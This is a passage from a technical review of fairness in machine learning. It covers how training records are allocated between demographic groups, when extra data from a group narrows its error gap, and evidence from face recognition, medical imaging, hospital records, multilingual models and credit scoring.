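A developer who cannot collect more records can give the existing ones different weights. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population but only 1% of a training set of 10,000. Importance weighting would make each of its 100 records count ten times. The weighted training error then matches the population's error on average, but the 100 records still contain only 100 people's information, and an unusual person among them has ten times the influence. Rolf and colleagues proved that unless the weights already match how much the losses vary within each group, a different split of the training set between groups, with different weights, would estimate the population's error more precisely.

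In the experiments, importance weighting had little effect on the census and online-course models and made the book-review model worse. On the two image datasets, the researchers also tried group distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the training error of the group with the highest error. It reduced the groups' errors more than importance weighting did, and sometimes also reduced the average error. Both methods helped most when a group was almost missing from the training set and less when the allocation was close to the best one, which suggests that they partly compensate for records the developer failed to collect.

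### Choosing an allocation from a pilot sample

A developer could collect a small pilot sample, fit the curves to it and use them to plan the main collection. Rolf and colleagues simulated this with a pilot of 2,500 history and 2,500 fantasy reviews from Goodreads. They used the fitted curves to choose the split between genres that they predicted would give the lowest error for the worse-off genre, then drew a new training set of 5,000 to 40,000 reviews. They repeated the procedure ten times.

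| New reviews | History share recommended, across ten trials | Best history share in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.0002 to 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 to 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 20,000 | 0.00005 to 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 40,000 | 0.00002 to 0.82 | 0.07 |

On average, the recommended allocations gave the worse-off genre a lower error than either an equal split or a split that matched the genres' popularity, without raising the average error. But for the largest training set, the recommended share of history reviews ranged from almost none to 82%, depending on which reviews happened to be in the pilot. A developer who runs only one pilot cannot tell whether it is misleading. The researchers advise particular caution when the main collection is much larger than the pilot.

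The wide range is less of a concern because the learning curve for fantasy reviews was very flat. According to the curve fitted to the full dataset, raising the number of fantasy reviews from 20,000 to 40,000 while keeping the total the same would lower the average error on fantasy reviews by less than 0.01 stars. When the error hardly depends on the allocation, the best allocation can't be estimated precisely, but a poor choice also adds little error.

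### When data from another source do harm

Adding one group's records can worsen predictions for another, although the shared term implies that it does no harm. This happened with the skin images, as it did with the hospital records. The ISIC collection combines several studies, and one of them, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images. Rolf and colleagues trained models with and without the SONIC images and tested them on images from the other studies. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random malignant image as more suspicious than a random benign one. The AUROC was 0.890 with the SONIC images and 0.905 without them, so discarding 44% of the training data improved the predictions.

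All the SONIC images are benign, and many contain coloured dots that make them easy to recognize. The model may have learned to associate features of that study with harmless lesions, which would not help on other images. Leaving out other studies with few malignant cases also tended to improve predictions for studies with many. A better formula would need a separate term for each data source that could be positive or negative.

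### One line for two different groups

The allocation rule applies when the model has a part for each group, such as an intercept, that can be learned only from that group's records. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (revised October 2026), Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney study a linear model with no such part, used for two groups whose best-fitting lines differ. One of their examples is lending, where the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits decisions based on race or sex. Lawyers commonly interpret the Act as ruling out separate models for different groups.

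The developer first decides how much weight to give each group's error. The target is the line that would have the lowest weighted error with unlimited data. A line estimated from a limited sample cannot have a lower weighted error than the target, but it can have a lower error for one of the groups.

Suppose a model has one feature, equally spread out in both groups, and the best slope is 1 for group A and 3 for group B. With equal weights, the target slope is 2, and each group's squared error is 1 above the minimum for that group. If the estimated slope is 2.1, group A's error rises by 0.21 and group B's falls by 0.19, so the average rises by only 0.01. A developer who checked only the average would conclude that the estimate was almost perfect, even though it had shifted a noticeable amount of error from group B to group A.

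Fallah and colleagues studied a simplified case in which the developer knows how the features vary. They proved that, in large samples, estimation lowers any given group's error with a probability close to one half. Averaged over many training sets, these gains and losses cancel, leaving an increase in both groups' error that is unequal if their features are distributed differently. In a simulation with 30 records from each group, estimation increased the error more for the group with more varied features.

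To divide a fixed number of records between the groups, they derive a version of a rule that Jerzy Neyman published for surveys in 1934. Neyman sampled each part of a population in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of the quantity he wanted to measure. In the simplest version for prediction,

n_A / n_B = (w_A × s_A × v_A) / (w_B × s_B × v_B),

where w is the weight on a group's error, s is the standard deviation of the noise in its outcomes and v is the standard deviation of its features. If the groups differ only in that group A's noise has twice the standard deviation, group A should supply two-thirds of the records.

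The two rules can give different allocations even when the developer's goal is the same. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the population and has the same noise and features as the majority, and each group's error is weighted by its population share. Neyman's rule assigns the minority 10% of the records, while Rolf and colleagues' rule, with an exponent of 1, assigns it 25%. They differ because a single shared line has no part that depends on the minority's records alone. Giving each group its own intercept would add such a part, and therefore a reason to oversample the minority.

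Neyman's rule is no longer the best guide if the groups differ greatly and the developer has to learn the distribution of their features from the same records. The target slope is a weighted average of the groups' best slopes, and the weights depend on how much the features vary in each group. Misjudging that variation matters more when the groups' slopes are further apart. In the example with slopes of 1 and 3, suppose the sample overstates the variance of group A's feature by 20%. Even if the developer knew both slopes exactly, the estimated target would be (1.2 × 1 + 3) / 2.2 = 1.91 instead of 2. With slopes of 1.9 and 2.1, the same mistake would give 1.99.

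This part of the error grows with the square of the distance between the groups' best lines. When the groups' features have similar tails, it is also proportional to 1/n_A + 1/n_B, which for a fixed total sample size is smallest when n_A equals n_B. The best allocation therefore moves from Neyman's rule towards an equal split as the groups become more different. Simulations showed the same shift.

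A lender that has application files for everyone, but repayment records for only some borrowers, can learn the distribution of features from the files. It can then follow Neyman's rule no matter how different the groups are. In a simulation of this case, the best share for one group was about 0.71, close to the 0.73 that the theory predicted. Without such files, developers can rely on the theory more for the direction of the shift than for the exact allocation, because the theory compares bounds that are accurate only up to constant factors.

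### Sampling from the worst-off group

A developer can also use the current model's errors, instead of forecasts, to decide which group to collect from. Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020) proposed a simple loop for this in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*. The developer measures each group's error on a comparison set, draws a new record from the group with the highest error, and uses it to adjust the model slightly. After many rounds, the developer uses the average of all the models from the loop.

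The aim is to make the highest group error as low as possible. Unlike a rule that requires equal errors, this goal justifies making predictions worse for one group only if that helps the worst-off group. For models such as linear and logistic regression, whose training loss has no misleading local minima, Abernethy and colleagues proved that the loop approaches the goal. After T rounds, the expected highest error exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most a constant divided by √T, plus an allowance for errors in the comparison set. Quadrupling the rounds halves the first term. The allowance depends on the group with the fewest comparison records, so a small group needs enough people in the comparison set as well as in the training set.

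They tested the loop on predictions of cannabis use for people in different countries, crime rates for communities with different majority races, and hospital readmission for patients of different ages. In the first two tests, which used fewer than 2,000 records each, the worst-off group's error fell while the errors of other groups typically rose. In the readmission test, which used 101,766 records, the loop improved predictions for the two oldest age groups on patients outside the training set. The tests show that the loop can change how well a model predicts for different groups, but all three used existing datasets, so they don't show what collecting new data would achieve.

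If one group is harder to predict, the loop may keep sampling from it long after its error has stopped falling. Abernethy and colleagues suggest drawing some records from the whole population instead, with a probability that the developer chooses. Raising this probability puts more weight on overall error and less on the worst-off group's error.

A group may also look well served only because the developer has tested the model on few of its members. *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (Shekhar, Fields and colleagues, 2021) therefore takes new data from the group with the highest plausible error, which is the measured error plus a margin for uncertainty. The margin is wide for groups with few records, so such a group can be chosen even when its measured error is low. The method also guarantees every group a minimum number of records, which grows more slowly than the total.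 A drawback is that each round requires two records, one to train the model and one to test it.

Consider a logistic regression trained on two invented groups, where the goal is to make the lower of the two groups' accuracies as high as possible. In one group, the positives and negatives are twice as far apart as in the other, which makes them easier to distinguish. The best result came when this easier group supplied about 23% of the training data, so an equal split would have given the harder group too little.

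Shekhar and colleagues also showed that the best mix gives every group the same error if two conditions hold: increasing a group's share always reduces its error, and the best classifier for any one group makes fewer errors on that group than on any other. They acknowledge that the second condition can fail when one group is much easier to classify, and Abernethy and colleagues argue that it often fails in practice. When it fails, sampling from the worst-off group can reduce that group's error without closing the gap.

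Both methods assume that the developer can request a labelled record from a chosen group at any time. This is realistic for photographs that someone can label in seconds, but less so for loans, whose outcomes take years to appear.

### The response to Gender Shades

In the Gender Shades audit, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classify a face as male or female. The test photographs showed members of parliament from several countries. All three products made many more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

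The companies released new versions within seven months of receiving the results. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and compared it with the original measurements from May 2017. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, depending on the company. The difference between the best-served and worst-served groups changed as follows:

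| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |

Overall error also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 points. The companies were able to narrow the gap substantially without making their products worse for anyone. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The error rate for darker-skinned women was 31.4% for Amazon and 22.5% for Kairos.

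Rolf and colleagues cite this episode as an example of targeted data collection. It shows that companies could reduce large gaps quickly once they tried. IBM and Microsoft attributed their improvements largely to better data, but outsiders do not know exactly what data the companies added or how they changed their algorithms, so they cannot tell how much of the improvement came from new records. The episode also concerns only one task. When the US standards agency NIST later tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on whether two photographs showed the same person, false matches were still 10 to 100 times more common for African American and Asian faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

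### Consent and surveillance

Collecting more data about a small group places a larger burden on each of its members. In the invented table above, giving the 10% minority a 31% share of the data makes each member about four times as likely as a member of the majority to supply a record. With an equal split, each member is nine times as likely. If the records are medical notes or photographs of faces, the burden is a loss of privacy, and it falls most heavily on the people who already get the worst predictions.

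Rolf and colleagues warn that careless targeted collection can subject groups to undue surveillance or bypass their consent. For example, IBM built its Diversity in Faces dataset after the audit to make face analysis work better for more people. It used photographs that Flickr users had shared under Creative Commons licences, but those users had no opportunity to agree to their photographs being used in face recognition.

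People may also object to the product itself. A face-recognition system that works better on darker-skinned women also helps police identify them, so these women might reasonably refuse to help improve it. In June 2020, after protests over policing in the United States, IBM withdrew from the face-recognition market, Amazon paused sales to police for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until there was a federal law. None of the formulas for the best allocation accounts for such objections, since they treat every record as equally acceptable to collect.

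When a group needs far more than its population share of the training data, Rolf and colleagues recommend asking why. The developer may have chosen features that describe the majority well and the minority badly. If so, collecting thousands more records from the minority would be an expensive and intrusive substitute for recording more relevant information about each person.

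## When does more data from a group fail to help it?

How records are allocated among groups matters only if a group's own records reduce its error more than other people's records do. For many groups they do not, and the own-group term in the learning curve is close to zero. New records can also make predictions worse for a group if they come from a source unlike the people the model will serve.

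### Changing the mix while keeping the total fixed

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) measured how much a group's own records matter, across many groups. They trained each model on a random sample of a dataset (pre-training) and then trained it further on a second set of records (fine-tuning). They made eleven versions of the second set, all the same size, in which a chosen group's share of the records rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

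| Data | Prediction | Some of the splits into two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | odd or even | red or green; low or high digits |
| Chest X-rays | fluid around the lungs | age, sex, ethnicity, direction of view |
| Skin images | malignant or benign | age, sex, body part, source of the image |
| Online comments | toxic or not | whether the comment mentions race, religion or sexual orientation |

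They then fitted a straight line relating each group's accuracy to its allocation. Accuracy here is the average of the accuracies among positives and among negatives. The slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. A slope of 0.14 means accuracy was 14 percentage points higher when the group supplied all the fine-tuning records than when it supplied none. For each split, the table gives the two groups' average slope when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network.

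| Split | Slope |
|---|---|
| Skin images, source | 0.129 |
| Comments, sexual orientation | 0.094 |
| Skin images, sex | 0.058 |
| Chest X-rays, direction of view | 0.034 |
| Chest X-rays, age | 0.009 |
| Chest X-rays, sex | 0.004 |
| Chest X-rays, ethnicity | −0.003 |

Fine-tuning only the last layer gave a slope of 0.002 for age in chest X-rays, no larger than its standard deviation, and lowered the slope for the source of skin images to 0.020. Splitting each dataset at random should give a slope of zero, but for skin images it gave −0.010, so slopes of about that size mean little in that dataset.

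Because the total number of records was fixed, a flat line means that a group's own records helped it about as much as records from other groups did. The records could still have been useful. A developer who wanted better predictions for older patients could have collected X-rays from patients of any age.

Alloula and colleagues also tried to fit the power law with a shared term, but the estimates were unstable. For side-view X-rays, the estimated floor was 0 with a standard deviation of 1.4, far larger than the floors of about 0.30 and 0.35 they estimated for women and men. Some groups gained nothing from their own records, so there was no downward curve to fit. Straight-line fits are more stable but less accurate at the extremes. Between 0% and 10%, and between 90% and 100%, the slopes were on average about twice as steep as over the whole range, so a straight line underestimates the harm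 to a group of leaving it out altogether.

### Why the usual predictors are unreliable

Alloula and colleagues found that new records did not consistently help a group more when it was scarce in the existing data, when the model did badly on it, or when one outcome was much rarer than the other, though developers commonly expect this. Patients with support devices, for example, made up less than a quarter of the chest X-ray data, but the slope for that split was only 0.010. In the skin images, all three correlations were close to zero.

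The comments were an exception, with a correlation of magnitude 0.93 between a group's initial accuracy and its benefit from more data, in the direction developers expect. The slopes in loss were steepest when comments were split by whether they mentioned sexual orientation or whether they mentioned race. Only 3% of comments mentioned sexual orientation and 9% mentioned race, and 26% of those comments were toxic, compared with about 10% of the rest. The usual predictors therefore worked for one dataset out of three, though the evidence is limited either way. The comments supplied only twelve groups, in six complementary pairs.

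A group's own records can also be more valuable when the group is harder to classify. Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*, generated data for men and women and flipped some of the women's labels at random. The more labels they flipped, the larger the share of women in the training set had to be to minimize the gap between men and women. That share also gave the highest overall accuracy. In a set of celebrity photographs, it was harder to tell whether men were blond than whether women were. A training set with 80% men narrowed the gap by 3.4 percentage points compared with an equal split and raised overall accuracy slightly. For chest X-rays, the best mix was 60% women.

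These results fit the others if a group can be "difficult" either because its training labels are wrong or because its outcomes are hard to predict. Claucich and colleagues seem to have left the test labels intact, because with 40% of the women's labels flipped, both groups still reached an accuracy of about 78%. If 40% of the women's test labels had also been wrong, no model could have scored much above 60% on them. The flipped labels therefore made women harder to learn about without making their outcomes less predictable. In terms of the group learning curve, they raised the scale but not the floor. Extra records can average out mislabelled ones, but they cannot lower a floor that comes from noise. A developer who sees only that a group's accuracy is low cannot tell whether mislabelled training records or unpredictable outcomes are responsible.

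### How differently the model represents two groups

Alloula and colleagues propose another way to predict whether more data from a group will help it. A neural network converts each image or text into a list of numbers called the latent representation (1,024 numbers in their chest X-ray model), and its last layer makes a prediction from that list. Their latent separation hypothesis is that a group's own records matter to the extent that the model represents its members differently from other people with the same outcome. If the lists for ill women resemble those for ill men, and the lists for healthy women resemble those for healthy men, a last layer trained on men should work for women too.

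To make this precise, they use the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if two groups' lists have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap. Suppose the distance between the groups is at most ε among positives and at most ε among negatives. Two developers start from the same pre-trained network, fine-tune only the last layer on training sets with different allocations, and test on the same population. Alloula and colleagues proved that, for either group,

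difference in group accuracy ≤ 2ε + difference in overall accuracy.

The proof starts from the fact that the people with a given outcome are a mixture of the two groups, so each group's distribution is within ε of the overall one. Any last layer's accuracy on a group is therefore within ε of its accuracy on everyone. It follows that two last layers' accuracies on a group can differ by at most 2ε more than their overall accuracies do. If ε is 0.05 and the overall accuracies differ by 0.01, the accuracies on a group differ by at most 0.11.

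The theorem rules out a large effect of allocation when separation is small, but it does not guarantee one when separation is large. Once ε reaches 0.5, the limit no longer rules out an effect of any size.

The same assumption, that the groups' lists differ by at most ε within each outcome, also prevents any last layer from producing a gap of more than ε in the false negative rate or the false positive rate. So when the theorem guarantees that allocation has little effect, the gaps in those rates are already small. A false negative gap of 0.20 requires an ε of at least 0.20, and the theorem would then allow allocation to change the group's accuracy by 0.40, so a developer can never use the theorem to show that more data won't reduce a large gap.

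Measuring ε is also difficult. Alloula and colleagues compare the groups on each number in the list separately and average the results. This misses differences in how the numbers combine, so it can understate the separation. Small samples overstate it, because two small groups differ by chance. In the skin images, even random groups had a measured distance above 0.25. The measurements are better for ranking splits than for estimating the theorem's limit.

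The measured distances between groups did fairly well as a ranking. The clearest test used the coloured digits, where a model has to recognize shapes but can ignore colour. The distance between low and high digits was 0.17, about twice the distance between red and green ones. Accuracy on low or high digits dropped sharply when the fine-tuning set contained few of them, while the mix of colours made almost no difference. The digit and colour splits both had equal group sizes, base rates and initial accuracy, so the usual predictors could not have distinguished them.

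On the three real datasets, groups with greater separation were more sensitive to how the training data was allocated. The correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 when the researchers fine-tuned whole networks or trained them from scratch. They then fine-tuned two medical models that other developers had trained on over a million images each. Balancing the X-rays by direction of view or type of scanner raised accuracy by two or three percentage points, but balancing by sex or ethnicity made little difference, as expected from the measured separation.

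Alloula and colleagues tested whether separation causes the sensitivity by training a chest X-ray model with a penalty for representing groups differently. The average slope fell from 0.010 to zero. However, overall accuracy also fell, from 0.794 to 0.737, and a model that has learned less about disease may respond less to any change in its training data. The researchers describe this evidence as preliminary.

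A developer with a pre-trained model can measure separation before collecting any data, which takes less compute than training models at many allocations. Alloula and colleagues warn that someone could misuse a low separation score to justify not collecting data on marginalized groups. They also point out that comparing white with non-white patients gives little information about the many groups classed as non-white.

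### When more images of women do not close the gap

Some gaps remain even when all the training data comes from the worse-served group. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024), a review, describes chest X-ray models trained only on women that still did worse on women than on men for some diseases, including pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). It suggests that the task may be harder on women's X-rays because breast tissue can cast a shadow over the lungs that also confuses radiologists.

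Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, tested the anatomical explanation on two public collections, NIH and CheXpert. They trained models on sets with no women, half women and only women. For pneumothorax, the NIH models did better on men at every mix, but the CheXpert models did better on women. If anatomy were the main cause, models should do worse on the same sex in both collections. The gap also remained after the researchers cropped the lower two-fifths of every image to remove the breasts.

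They then tested models trained on one collection with images from the other. Large gaps appeared only on the NIH images, whichever collection the model was trained on, so the cause seems to lie in the images or labels used for testing. The labels are a plausible cause because software had extracted them from radiologists' reports and could record "no change from previous" as a healthy result. More training images of women cannot correct a wrong label in the test set. Weng and colleagues did find that the mix of men and women affected accuracy, strongly for some diseases, but it did not explain all of the gaps.

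In another case, a model outlined women's left kidneys slightly better when it was trained on men's scans instead of women's. Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024), in *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex*, trained models to outline organs in abdominal CT scans, some on men's scans only and others on an equal number of women's. In one collection, the model trained on men did better on women's left kidneys by 1.25% on a standard measure of overlap. In a second collection, the model trained on women did about 6% worse on men's kidneys than the model trained on men. Kidney volume varied more among the men in that collection, with a standard deviation of 80 mL against 69 mL, and Čevora and colleagues hypothesize that the men's scans may have covered most of the women's range but not the reverse. If they are right, a training set needs variety in the organs themselves, and the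 patients' sex is only a rough guide to that.

### Records from another source

Splitting the skin images by source gave the steepest slope of all the splits. Sources can differ so much that adding one does harm, as the SONIC images did for Rolf and colleagues. Shen and colleagues call the choice of whether to add a source the data addition dilemma. More records reduce variance, but records from elsewhere make the training set less like the population the model will be used on.

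In the simplest example from Shen and colleagues, the distance between a mixed training set and the target population is the average of the sources' distances, weighted by their shares. Suppose a hospital has 1,500 records at a distance of 0 and adds records from another hospital at a distance of 0.4. Adding 1,500 records raises the training set's distance to 0.2, and adding 4,500 raises it to 0.3. For a wide family of distance measures, Shen and colleagues proved that a new source increases the distance if it is further from the target than the existing mix by a large enough margin. A greater distance raises an upper limit on the error, but not necessarily the error itself.

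They tested this by predicting deaths in intensive care at the 12 hospitals that Tan and colleagues later studied. Adding the records of one hospital raised the AUROC by 0.08 at a second hospital and lowered it by 0.01 at a third. Differences in the patients' age, sex, ethnicity and death rates did not predict how well a model from one hospital would work at another. How easily a simple classifier could tell the two hospitals' patients apart was a better guide, though a weak one (correlation −0.30). At one hospital, adding records from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUROC from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding records from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826.

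The benefit did not reliably extend to the worst-served group. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals cut that group's accuracy from 0.75 to 0.50 at the same hospital, but raised it from 0.58 to 0.83 at another. Both changes probably involve a handful of people. Only 42 of the first hospital's 2,529 patients were Black and 48 were "Other", so a test set of 400 would contain seven or eight from each group, and a fall from 0.75 to 0.50 could mean two more patients were misclassified.

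Tan and colleagues looked for a rule for choosing which hospital's data to add to help a particular group. They tried the hospital with the most patients from the group, the one with the highest share of such patients, and the one whose patients in that group were most similar. None of these choices reliably improved accuracy for the group. Changes in accuracy did follow changes in what they call mean discrepancy, the difference between the share of a group that the model predicts will die and the share that does.

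Part of that relationship is arithmetic, because the mean discrepancy can never exceed the error, so lowering one tends to lower the other. If a model makes 2 false positives and 10 false negatives among 100 patients, its error is 0.12 and its mean discrepancy is 0.08. A developer can calculate the discrepancy only after training on the combined data, and only if the outcomes are known, so it can only be used to check a hospital's data after the fact. The discrepancy does suggest one way that pooling can hurt. One of the 12 hospitals had a death rate of 1.9%, compared with 5% to 10% at the others, and adding its records could make a model predict too few deaths elsewhere.

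### Training on much of the web

*Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (Diaz and Madaio, 2023) argues that training the largest models on billions of web pages and images does not solve the problem of small groups. A scaling law is a learning curve for such models, usually a power law, and it depends on the metric used to measure performance. That metric reflects the people in the evaluation data. Larger datasets contain more communities, which can disagree about what a good answer is. The risk that a single metric misrepresents some of them therefore grows with the data, and a law that holds for the average score may fail for particular communities. Diaz and Madaio also cite the "curse of multilinguality". When a model of limited size learns more languages, they must share its capacity, and performance tends to fall most for those with little text.

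The argument is conceptual, and its last step proves a weaker claim than the one in the title. Adding a community to the evaluation data reveals an existing disagreement but does not make the model worse for that community.

In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) give the most direct evidence that more data can help underrepresented groups. They trained models on 1, 10 and 100 billion image-text pairs, with the same amount of computing for each. Going from 10 to 100 billion made no significant difference on standard benchmarks, which mostly reflect Western content. But one model's accuracy at recognizing where photographs of household life came from rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. Performance also improved in languages with little text online, including Telugu, which makes up less than 0.04% of the web. Differences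 in error between groups narrowed, but biased associations between gender and occupation did not change.

Here under-represented groups gained most from more data, even though nobody had collected it specifically for them. Each group's share of the data still mattered. When Wang and colleagues raised the shares of seven rare languages from between 0.001% and 0.267% to 1% each, results for those languages improved considerably, with little effect on widely used ones. A common filter that keeps only well-matched images and captions had the opposite effect, because it removed much of the culturally diverse material.

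Most other recent studies compare small models with large ones instead of testing the effect of more data, and their results are mixed. In *Ticket-Bench* (2025), a test of AI agents in several languages, the spread in accuracy between languages shrank as models got larger in two model families and grew in three. *CultureForest* (2026) reports that larger models reasoned better about cultural norms, but the gap between the best-served and worst-served countries did not shrink and sometimes widened. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) found no reliable evidence that larger models narrow the gap between English and other languages, even on questions that need no regional knowledge.

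Missing data may explain some of this. *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* (2026) tests how well models locate objects described in different languages. With a larger model, the gap between high-resource and low-resource languages widened from 0.114 to 0.143. Yet Arabic and Chinese, which the study counts as low-resource although they appear often in the training data, both improved. Competition between languages seems to matter mainly for small models. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) added languages to the fine-tuning data and found that low-resource languages generally gained most. Accuracy declined clearly only for the smallest model, on one of two tasks, after four or five languages.

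All these studies apply one metric to everyone, so they do not address Diaz and Madaio's point that communities may want different things from a model. They also assume that more text is available. According to *ATLAS* (2025), even in Hindi, Hebrew or Swahili it can be very difficult to collect enough text to train a large model without repeating it, and the model learns less from each repetition.

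## What can be done about a gap that more data will not close?

A gap that more data will not close comes from a difference between the groups' floors, the levels of error that would remain with unlimited data. Lowering a floor caused by noise requires new information about people, while lowering one caused by bias requires a different kind of model. A learning curve does not show whether the cause is noise or bias, but experiments can help. If a more flexible model lowers a group's floor, part of the floor was bias. If several very different models level off at about the same error, noise is the more likely cause. Deciding between them is still a judgement, because Chen and colleagues point out that no estimate of noise has a guaranteed rate of improvement without assumptions about the data.

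### Recording new variables

Suppose 100 borrowers have the same recorded features, and 80 of them repay. The optimal prediction is that all of them will repay, which is wrong about 20. The lender then records how long each person has held their job. This splits the borrowers into a group of 75, of whom 72 repay, and a group of 25, of whom 8 repay. The optimal prediction for the group of 25 is now default, so the errors fall to 3 + 8 = 11, and the noise falls from 0.20 to 0.11.

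A variable can be informative without reducing the number of errors. If the variable had divided the borrowers into two groups of 50, with 45 repaying in one and 35 in the other, the best prediction would still be "repay" for everyone, and it would still be wrong about 20 people. The squared error of the predicted probabilities would fall from 0.16 to 0.15. That might help a lender that sets interest rates by risk, but not one that approves everyone who is more likely than not to repay.

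Chen and colleagues use clusters that can suggest where to look for missing variables, and they advise estimating how useful a new variable would be before collecting it for a large sample.

### Why credit scores predict less well for minority borrowers

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured a gap of this kind in American credit scores. They used the credit records of 50 million people and inferred from names and addresses who belonged to a racial or ethnic minority. Because lenders never learn whether the applicants they reject would have repaid a mortgage, they counted applicants as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on another debt, such as a credit card or car loan, within two years of applying. By this measure, VantageScore 3.0, a widely used score, had an AUROC of 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants.

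To find out whether the scoring model was the cause, they trained their own models on the records of 364,979 applicants. The table shows the AUROC of boosted trees with 219 variables and of VantageScore on the same test data.

| Model | Non-minority | Minority | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VantageScore | 0.829 | 0.774 | 0.055 |
| One model for everyone | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 |
| A separate model for each group | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 |
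| One model, groups weighted equally | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 |

Separate models and reweighting made almost no difference, and random forests and logistic regression gave the same result. Replacing VantageScore with boosted trees still improved the rankings, but by about the same amount for both groups, so most of the gap remained. The boosted trees ranked minority applicants more accurately than VantageScore ranked everyone else, though they had the advantage of training on exactly the outcome that the test measured.

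Blattner and Nelson then sorted applicants into nine types of credit file, according to how much history the file held, whether it showed past defaults and whether it included a mortgage. Minority applicants more often had the types of file from which the score predicts poorly. This difference accounted for 46% of the gap between minority and non-minority applicants, and the same calculation gave 53% for the gap between low-income and other applicants.

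In their data, 24% of minority applicants and 11% of non-minority applicants had a "thin" file, meaning one with few accounts or a short history, that showed a serious default. Thin files with no past default were about equally common in both groups, at 14% and 15%, so the finding is often summed up too broadly as a problem of thin files. A lack of files is not the main problem either. According to *The Determinants of Credit Access in the United States*, more than 90% of American adults have a credit file, and the share varies little between demographic groups.

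Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* interprets the estimate to mean that fuller and more varied files could eliminate half the disparity in accuracy. This assumes that people who acquired a fuller file would become as predictable as those who already have one. The two groups may differ in other ways, and Blattner and Nelson call their calculation back-of-the-envelope for reasons like this.

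Nobody has yet identified a variable that would close the remaining half or so of the gap, which is concentrated among people with no past default. Among those with thin files, the AUROC was 0.827 for non-minority and 0.752 for minority applicants, compared with 0.688 and 0.665 for thin files with a serious default. Payday lenders do not report to the main credit bureaus, but adding payday-loan records from a specialist bureau did not narrow the gap. Another possible explanation is that minority borrowers have less stable incomes, which would make a first default harder to foresee from a credit report.

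Blattner and Nelson estimated the gap's effect on loan approvals using a model of how lenders combine the credit score with other information. If the score were as precise for minority applicants as for others, lenders would approve 45.4% of minority applicants instead of 37.4%. The approval rate for non-minority applicants was 54.5%, so this would remove about half the difference between the two groups' approval rates. For low-income applicants, the approval rate would rise by only 0.8 percentage points. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, such as normally distributed errors in the score, and they do not show which data would make the score more precise.

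The remedy is also difficult in credit because people build a credit record by borrowing, so those whom lenders reject have less chance to build the record that would make them predictable. Blattner and Nelson conclude that better scoring methods may not be enough, and that people may need more opportunities to build a record.

### Changing the model

When the gap that remains comes from bias, changing the model may reduce it without new variables. In the earlier linear model with one feature, equally spread out in both groups, the best slope is 1 for group A and 3 for group B. If group A makes up 80% of the population, the best single slope is 1.4. The squared error above the minimum is then 0.16 for group A and 2.56 for group B, however many records the developer collects. Allowing each group its own slope reduces both to zero.

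For images and text, the obvious way to get a more flexible model is to use a larger one. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compares vision-language models of different sizes. These models answer questions about images and had no training specific to the test questions. The table gives averages over five sets of images, four of people and one of birds, for the smallest and largest model in each family.

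| Family | Parameters (billions) | Accuracy | Group gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 | 7 → 34 | 68.2% → 70.8% | 3.9 → 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 → 72 | 77.4% → 78.4% | 2.9 → 3.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 → 27 | 67.3% → 75.8% | 10.5 → 3.2 |
| Llama 3.2 | 11 → 90 | 74.5% → 76.0% | 10.1 → 11.1 |

The largest model was more accurate than the smallest in every family, but it had a narrower gap in only one. Switching families often affected the gap more than choosing a larger model did. Among models with roughly 30 billion parameters, the gap was 3.2 points for Gemma, 7.3 for LLaVA and 7.7 for Qwen. Tan, Hu and Zhang recommend comparing families before paying for a larger model.

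All these models are from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The comparison also does not isolate bias, because the families differ in their training data as well as their design. A larger model removes bias only where the smaller one was too inflexible, and some of these gaps may have come from noise or from too few training images of one group.

Choosing the model with the smallest gap can be a mistake, because a model with a larger gap may be more accurate for both groups. When models judged whether a person's face was visible in a photograph, the largest LLaVA model had a gap of only 0.7 points between men and women, but its accuracy was about 58% for both. The largest Qwen model had a gap of 6.0 points, but its accuracy was about 64% for one sex and 70% for the other.

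### The No-Free-Fairness theorems

*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) proves three theorems about how far a developer can reduce disparity. They concern noise, limited samples and the choice of model. The paper measures disparity as the ratio of two groups' errors instead of the difference between them.

For the first theorem, let group B make up a share s of the population. For any classifier, let r be the ratio E_A / E_B. Let E_B* be the lowest error that any classifier could have on group B, and suppose that noise keeps it above zero. The theorem is that the overall error is at least r × E_B* if r is at most 1, and at least (1 − s) × r × E_B* if r is greater than 1. The proof takes two lines:

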